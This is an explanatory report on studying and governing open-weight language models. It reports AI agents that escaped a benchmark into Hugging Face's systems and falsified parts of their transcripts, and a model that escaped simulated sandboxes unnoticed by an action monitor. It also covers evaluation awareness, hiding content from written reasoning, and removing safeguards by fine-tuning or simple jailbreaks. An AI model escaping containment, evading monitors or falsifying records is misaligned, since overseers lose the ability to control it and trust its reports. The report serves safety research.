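*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looks for evaluation awareness in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. It uses 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt tells the model that it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At each layer, the vector *v* is the average last-token activation for the real-user prompts minus the average for the evaluator prompts. An activation's score is its component along *v*, so a low score means that the activation resembles those from the evaluator prompts.

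The researchers then scored 100 real chats and 100 questions from the honesty benchmark MASK, and repeated this with ten different samples. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen chat scores higher than a randomly chosen MASK question, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

Every model's AUROC was above 0.7 at its best layer. Choosing the best of many layers overstates the result somewhat, and AUROC was below 0.5 at several layers, especially in the Olmo models.

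The models almost never mentioned being in a test. Heidari and colleagues collected three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions, and GPT-5.4 rated them from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing strategy because of it). Depending on the model, 93.9% to 99.8% of answers scored 0.

The activations also didn't predict which answers would mention a test. The correlation between the two scores never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, and in four of the six models, random directions correlated more strongly. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it seems, because all 1,000 prompts were test questions and nearly all the answers scored 0, which left little variation to correlate.

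Steering activations towards the evaluator side raised the average rating by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models where the researchers tried it. But *v* comes from prompts that mention an evaluator, so steering with it may simply make the model more likely to talk about evaluators.

Models may also tell tests from chats by their format. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models judge whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. The best, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. They then used 5,733 prompts that paired each format with each purpose, such as a real request laid out like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, no better than guessing. Heidari and colleagues compared real chats with benchmark questions, so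 format may explain some of their result too. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Devbunova in which probes trained on prompts that separate format from purpose still found a genuine signal.

Nayan and colleagues also measured how often 35 models answered harmful requests. The average rate was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt mentioned a grader, but also to 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real. The drops may therefore be due to the added emphasis rather than to the models recognising a test.

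### When written reasoning reveals less

Developers and outside evaluators currently rely heavily on the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, AISI, 2 December 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article about the report, cites its finding that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words.

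In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs where it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

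The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can also reason better without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give a model more control over what its written reasoning shows.

A calculation that a model doesn't write down still has to pass through its activations, so someone with the weights can look for it there. Outsiders can't do this with a closed model. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security benchmark and into Hugging Face's systems. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written, and the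 agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. METR couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said was no longer available even to its own researchers.

Access to activations might not have explained the incident. Henry quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", including long tasks by agents. In tests on ordinary behaviour, Karvonen and colleagues found that three reading tools failed to improve an AI agent's predictions.

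### What weights don't show about training

A model's weights don't record which training examples produced a behaviour. Anthropic's researchers could trace Claude Opus 4.6's stray Russian answers to faulty training examples because they had the training data. A user of Kimi K3 could suspect the training data but couldn't search it.

The non-profit institute Ai2 publishes much more than the weights of its Olmo models. Its *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and evaluations among the materials it releases. The table compares what outsiders can learn with different kinds of access.

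| Question | Closed service | Weights only | Weights, data and checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the model answer a prompt? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How likely was an answer it didn't give? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Do its activations contain a piece of information? | No | Often | Often |
| Does changing an activation change its behaviour? | No | Yes | Yes |
| At what stage of training did a behaviour appear? | No | No | Yes |
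| Did the training data include a test's questions? | Indirect evidence | Indirect evidence | Yes |
| Which data caused a behaviour? | No | No | Sometimes, by retraining without the data |

Heidari and colleagues used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to find out when evaluation awareness appears. The base models' activations already separated real chats from tests, and supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer. Fine-tuning also changed the direction *v*, whose cosine similarity to the base model's direction was 0.72 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 in the 32-billion one. Later training stages hardly changed it (similarities were at least 0.998). In the smaller model, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers with any sign of awareness from 0.5% to 3.7%.

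Ai2 describes other studies that needed more than weights. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions in the training data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. Another group searched the data to study how models reason about drug names.

Even complete data isn't enough to identify a cause. Finding Russian answers in the data shows that the model could have learned the habit there. A stronger test is to train two copies from a checkpoint saved before the model saw those examples, one with them and one without. This is affordable for a small model, but few outsiders could repeat a large model's training.

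The missing data is also why the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objects to calling open-weight models open source. It holds that users of open-source AI must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose, and must have what they need to do so. For a model, that includes the training code and the data, or a full description of any data the developer can't legally share. The definition treats checkpoints as only "nice to have", so Olmo exceeds its requirements by releasing them. Kimi K3 would fall short even if its developer released the data, because its licence restricts some commercial uses.

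The Open Source Initiative also argues that open weights limit outside contributions to "superficial fine-tuning". This overstates the limits, since users can also edit facts stored in a model, merge models and change activations. But the Initiative is right that nobody can reproduce a model, or fully audit how it was made, from its weights alone.

### Do findings carry over to the strongest closed models?

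Research on small open-weight models would be more useful if its findings also applied to closed ones. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested whether directions found in one model work in another. They ran the same unlabelled prompts through both and fitted a matrix *M* that predicts one model's activations from the other's:

*h*(model B) ≈ *M* *h*(model A)

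A linear map *M* turns a direction *v* in model A into a direction *Mv* in model B. Tests of this mapping covered 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and used a refusal direction, a direction for correct answers and a sentiment probe.

How well the directions transferred depended on the prompts used to fit *M*. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, and the prompts are all recipes that change only the first. These prompts give no information about how *M* should treat the second number, so a refusal direction that depends on it won't transfer. Across more than 16,000 runs, more of the effect tended to carry over when the prompts scored higher on a measure of how well they covered the relevant directions.

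This is good evidence that open-weight models share some of their internal structure. But outsiders can't use the method on a closed model, because fitting *M* requires activations from both models. By contrast, the 2025 survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* argues that the most advanced models differ so much in data and design that each needs its own analysis.

Some properties change with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes detect evaluation awareness more easily in larger models, and that the trend follows a power law. Nayan and colleagues, who asked the models instead of probing them, found that size mattered less. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. The layers to examine may also differ, since *Representational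 Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) reports that the depth of the signal changes with size.

Small models may not show behaviours found in the strongest models. Training on insecure code made GPT-4o broadly misaligned but had little effect on most open-weight models. In Heidari and colleagues' tests, at most 6.1% of any model's answers showed signs of awareness. Claude Mythos 5.2, however, considered whether it was in a test in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技. The tests differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap this large is a reason not to assume that small models can stand in for the strongest ones.

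The largest open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they would be better substitutes. But most of the models in the CSET study had 7 to 70 billion parameters, and Heidari and colleagues lacked the computing power to steer even their 31- and 49-billion-parameter models. Steering one model at ten layers and ten strengths on 1,000 prompts requires generating 100,000 answers.

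Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would fill 20 H100 processors with 80 GB each, leaving almost no working memory. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour each, the processors would cost about $55 an hour. A university group could pay for a short experiment, but a long search over layers and steering strengths, or training a set of sparse autoencoders, would cost far more. Shared facilities such as NDIF can spread the cost of keeping a large model loaded.

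### Structured access for researchers

A developer could also let selected researchers examine a closed model without releasing its weights, an arrangement called structured access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) argues that access to internals allows the most accurate evaluations. But outside evaluators can usually only send prompts and read the answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

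Developers have a security reason to be cautious about sharing activations, which can reveal weights. A researcher who sees both the input *x* and the output *y* = *Wx* of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can solve for all 16.8 million of its weights using 4,096 linearly independent inputs. A service could prevent this by returning only results, such as a probe's accuracy, or by limiting which activations a researcher can download.

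Most of the software for this exists, since a developer could run a service like NDIF on its own servers. Alternatively, evaluators could work at the developer's offices or in a "clean room", an isolated environment for analysing confidential material.

Structured access would let outsiders study the strongest models directly, and the developer could end that access if someone misused it. But the developer would decide who gets access, which experiments they may run and how long each version stays available. During the CSET study, for example, OpenAI cut the amount of data customers could upload for fine-tuning from 1 GB to 512 MB. Other researchers can't repeat an experiment on a closed model unless they get the same access, whereas anyone with enough hardware can repeat one on downloaded weights.

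## Safeguards and responsibility after weights are released

A company that serves a closed model can change the model or cut off a user at any time. Once it publishes the weights, it can no longer change downloaded copies or cut off the people who use them. Some safeguards then stop working, others become easy to alter, and it gets harder to say who is responsible for what a modified copy does.

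### Safeguards around a model and in its weights

Companies that run models as online services add separate safeguards. One program checks requests, another checks answers, and staff look for patterns of misuse and close accounts. A download of the weights includes none of this. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA publish filters to go with their open-weight models, but a filter works only if the user's software runs it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can easily disable such filters. The developer also cannot monitor requests on a user's own computer or cut off access by closing an account.

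Developers also train safeguards into the weights, mainly refusals of harmful requests. These come with the download, but further training can weaken or remove them, by accident or on purpose. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of removal at about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, the Z.ai model that leads open-weight models in computer security. According to Casper and colleagues, enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removal expensive.

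A developer also can't recall released weights. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users too much and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for all its users. It couldn't do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could take down its own copy and publish a corrected one, but people could still use and share the old files.

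### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers usually test an open-weight model's safety by counting how often the released version refuses harmful requests. This gives little information about what the model can do after someone retrains it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

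The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical experts and a computing budget of at least a million dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first produced a version of the model that almost never refused requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in two risk areas, biology and cybersecurity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| What the tests covered | Practical laboratory knowledge, errors in experiments, and the stages of creating a biological threat | Puzzles from hacking contests, and attacks on simulated networks |
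| Comparison models | OpenAI's closed model o3, and the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | o3 |
| Effect of the added training | Large on several tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight, and within the margin of error |
| Result compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests, worse on the other three | No better on any test |

OpenAI mainly wanted to know whether the retrained model reached "High" capability in its risk framework. In biology, this means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below that level, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too.

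Wallace and colleagues also examined how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already download. In biology, the retrained version was generally the strongest open-weight model, but the comparison exaggerates its lead because the other models hadn't been retrained. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored about as well as gpt-oss did before retraining.

In cybersecurity, no model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The retrained gpt-oss managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Practice on security puzzles did little to correct these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on their own machine, but would risk detection on someone else's live system.

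A more determined attacker might have got better results, because the researchers used fairly small training sets and simple tools. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.

### How later models change the picture

The cybersecurity findings no longer describe the best open-weight models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected defenders five months earlier because of its hacking abilities. According to Vonk's summary, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. In a set of 100 other programs, it took full control of 4%, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview and none for its predecessor,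 GLM-5.2.

Groups other than Anthropic, which sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, also found GLM-5.3 unusually capable. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. Irregular's tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.3 can clearly carry out longer attacks than gpt-oss could.

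The study is therefore poor evidence about the risk of open-weight models today. Its method is still useful because it tests the model an attacker could make as well as the one the developer releases. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can remove hazardous text before training so that the model never learns the facts in it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. A milder version used a small classifier to restore harmless documents in the last stage. Filtering used less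 than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects close to biological weapons, whose answers are not dangerous in themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, versus 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a harder format that required rating each answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

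The researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. Filtering withstood this training more than ten times longer than the defences that developers apply to finished models. One such defence, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes hazardous text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

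Filtered models could still use hazardous information that a user supplied, such as a summary of a scientific paper. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences work well together. No defence withstood further training combined with supplied information. In such cases the model may add little, because the user has already found the information.

Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced this way, and found no clear difference in biology scores. The remaining half was probably enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly all the text on their subject. Filtering may also be less suitable for computer security, where attackers and defenders need much the same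 knowledge. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model hard to retrain. Some methods simulate a hostile fine-tuning run during training and adjust the weights so that the run achieves less. Their inventors often report that these defences resist thousands of training examples. But when other researchers attacked such defences, the best withstood only several hundred fine-tuning steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Defences that lasted longer tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

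The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues ran for 10,000 steps and took about 17 hours on two H200 processors, or 34 GPU hours. That much computing would cost roughly $100 at the October 2026 price of an H100, a slightly older processor. Attackers may find it harder to obtain suitable training text than to pay for computing, but Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Most tests of these defences cover only fine-tuning, although other changes to a model can also weaken its safeguards.

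### Staged release

A developer can keep control for longer by widening access in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. At first only trusted partners could use the model, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). Z.ai had published the weights by early September, so this stage lasted three weeks at most. During such a stage, a developer can watch how people use the model, correct faults, or decide against publishing the weights, but it can't do anything about problems that people discover after the weights are published.

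Casper and colleagues also describe splitting the model, so that the developer publishes some layers and runs the rest on its own servers. The user's computer and the server would have to exchange activations for every token, which would slow the model down. Users might also reconstruct the private layers from their inputs and outputs, a risk developers also face when they share activations with researchers. Another option is to encrypt the model so that it runs only on inputs the developer has encrypted. Current methods can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, hundreds of times smaller than an 8-billion-parameter model.

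### Sixteen unsolved problems

In a March 2026 paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Casper and colleagues identify 16 open technical problems in five areas. They also checked what developers reported about each area in the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models of 2025.

| Area | Open problems | Example | Models whose developers reported work on it |
|---|---|---|---|
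| Choosing training data | 3 | Can filtering remove dangerous skills that are closely tied to useful ones? | 6 of 10 |
| Training against tampering | 3 | How can a model resist using harmful information that a user supplies? | 0 of 10 |
| Testing after tampering | 4 | Which changes must testers try in order to find the worst case? | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Staged release | 3 | How easily can users reconstruct layers that the developer keeps private? | 0 of 10 |
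| Tracing models | 3 | How can a hidden mark in the weights survive fine-tuning, merging and quantization? | 0 of 10 |

Developers may have done more than they reported. They have little commercial reason to fund this research, since any safeguard they build will resist only a limited amount of tampering.

Without progress on tracing, it will be hard to hold people responsible for modified models. The marks currently used to identify models can become undetectable after quantization or fine-tuning. Researchers can compare two sets of weights to tell whether one model comes from the other, but mapping all the models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons. These methods also can't yet handle models merged from several others.

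### Who answers for a modified model

A licence is the developer's main legal control over people who download a model. Many open-weight models use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, which allows almost any use and disclaims liability for harm. Other licences set conditions for large businesses, as Kimi K3's does, or forbid certain harmful uses, as Meta's Llama licences do. To enforce these terms, the developer has to find out who broke them, which is difficult when a model runs on private machines. Licences therefore affect established companies much more than anonymous attackers.

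Hosting platforms can limit how widely a modified model spreads. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a November article on the news site Transformer, reports that in July Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. The company's policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. But a model that never refuses wasn't necessarily designed for any of these purposes.

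Hugging Face has not made clear which models it will remove. In early October it took down a modified version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Other models by the same maker stayed up, including another modified GLM-5.3 that, according to its maker, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Models that other people openly advertised for attacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only one.

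Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made versions to everyone makes misuse easier. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a tool for removing refusals, replies that the tool only turns a model into an "answering machine". *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the article, adds that Weidmann attributes most of the demand to legitimate research. Woodward agrees that models without safeguards help security professionals investigate weaknesses. The researcher Andrew Arditi suggests a compromise in which users could customise a model without removing nearly all its restrictions.

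In the European Union, the AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model certain duties, such as documenting how it trained the model. Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 explain when someone who modifies a model also counts as a provider:

computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original amount, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. The modifier's duties then cover only the modification. The surveying firm's fine-tuning run took 6.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, about 1/50,000 of the lower limit.

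People who remove safeguards will usually stay below the limit too. The longest attacks by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens on models trained on 550 billion, which is about 0.06% of the original computing, compared with a limit of 33%. The rule therefore covers people who have built something close to a new model rather than those who have made an existing one more dangerous. Other rules still apply below the limit. For example, the AI Act has separate rules for products that contain AI, and using a modified model to break into a computer is the same crime as doing so with any other tool.

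Many companies don't know which models their products contain. In November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn that anyone can download a model, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The investigation covered Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

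### The case for open release

Supporters of open release argue that it lets outsiders examine a model without the developer's permission and find faults that the developer missed or does not want to publicise. A company can keep confidential material on its own machines, as the surveying firm could with its reports. Vonk adds that nobody can withdraw, reprice or quietly change a model on the user's own computer.

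Local control proved useful to Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Gil's *We Used AI to Catch the First Confirmed AI Agent Breach* (2026) reports that the attack began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software. Hugging Face used AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that the company turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2 after commercial models refused to help. A closed model's safeguards can hinder defenders as well as attackers, and only the developer can relax them.

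Open-weight models also help defenders find weaknesses cheaply. Z.ai says GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old (SC Media, *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*, 2026).

Competition is another reason to publish weights. If every strong model were closed, a few companies would set the prices and decide what everyone else could do with AI. The House report is strongly critical of Chinese models, but it finds that American companies adopt them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best models. It recommends building an American alternative. Many of its objections, such as the influence of the Chinese government and dependence on Chinese suppliers, are about where the models come from, not whether their weights are public.

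### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction reply that a developer can't undo an open release. If a closed model turns out to help attackers, the company can add a filter, ban the users involved or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, and may never find out who is misusing them.

Some of this misuse has already happened. Casper and colleagues cite research showing that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The House report describes breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. This case shows that attackers use open-weight models, but not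 that the attacks would have failed without one.

The safeguards on some releases are also weak from the start. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. An attacker who failed with these techniques could still retrain GLM-5.3, but not Claude.

### Where the two sides part

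Much of the dispute is about how much risk a release adds beyond what people can already do. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with existing open-weight models and concluded that it added little. They also warned that small increases can add up to a dangerous level. Suppose a dangerous skill is scored out of 100 and each new model scores 4 points higher than the best one available. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases the score has risen by 40 points. Developers who want to prevent this also need a fixed limit that doesn't move when someone else releases a stronger model.

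There is little evidence of actual harm from GLM-5.3. On 6 October, more than a month after the model's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it, which he thinks weakens the case for banning open models (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The absence of such reports is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. But attackers who run a model privately leave no record with its developer, so investigators may not learn which model they used, and a month is a short time to plan an attack, carry it out and have it traced.

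The other disagreement is about whether defenders have enough time to prepare. Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months, which defenders can use to find and repair weaknesses. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders for this reason, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's model reached a similar level about five months after Mythos Preview was announced. People who think this gap is long enough can accept open releases that lag behind closed ones. But the House report argues that the United States can no longer rely on a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

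Finding a vulnerability protects users only once developers have written a fix and users have installed it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. With such a model freely available, defenders' head start is only the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, however long it was before.
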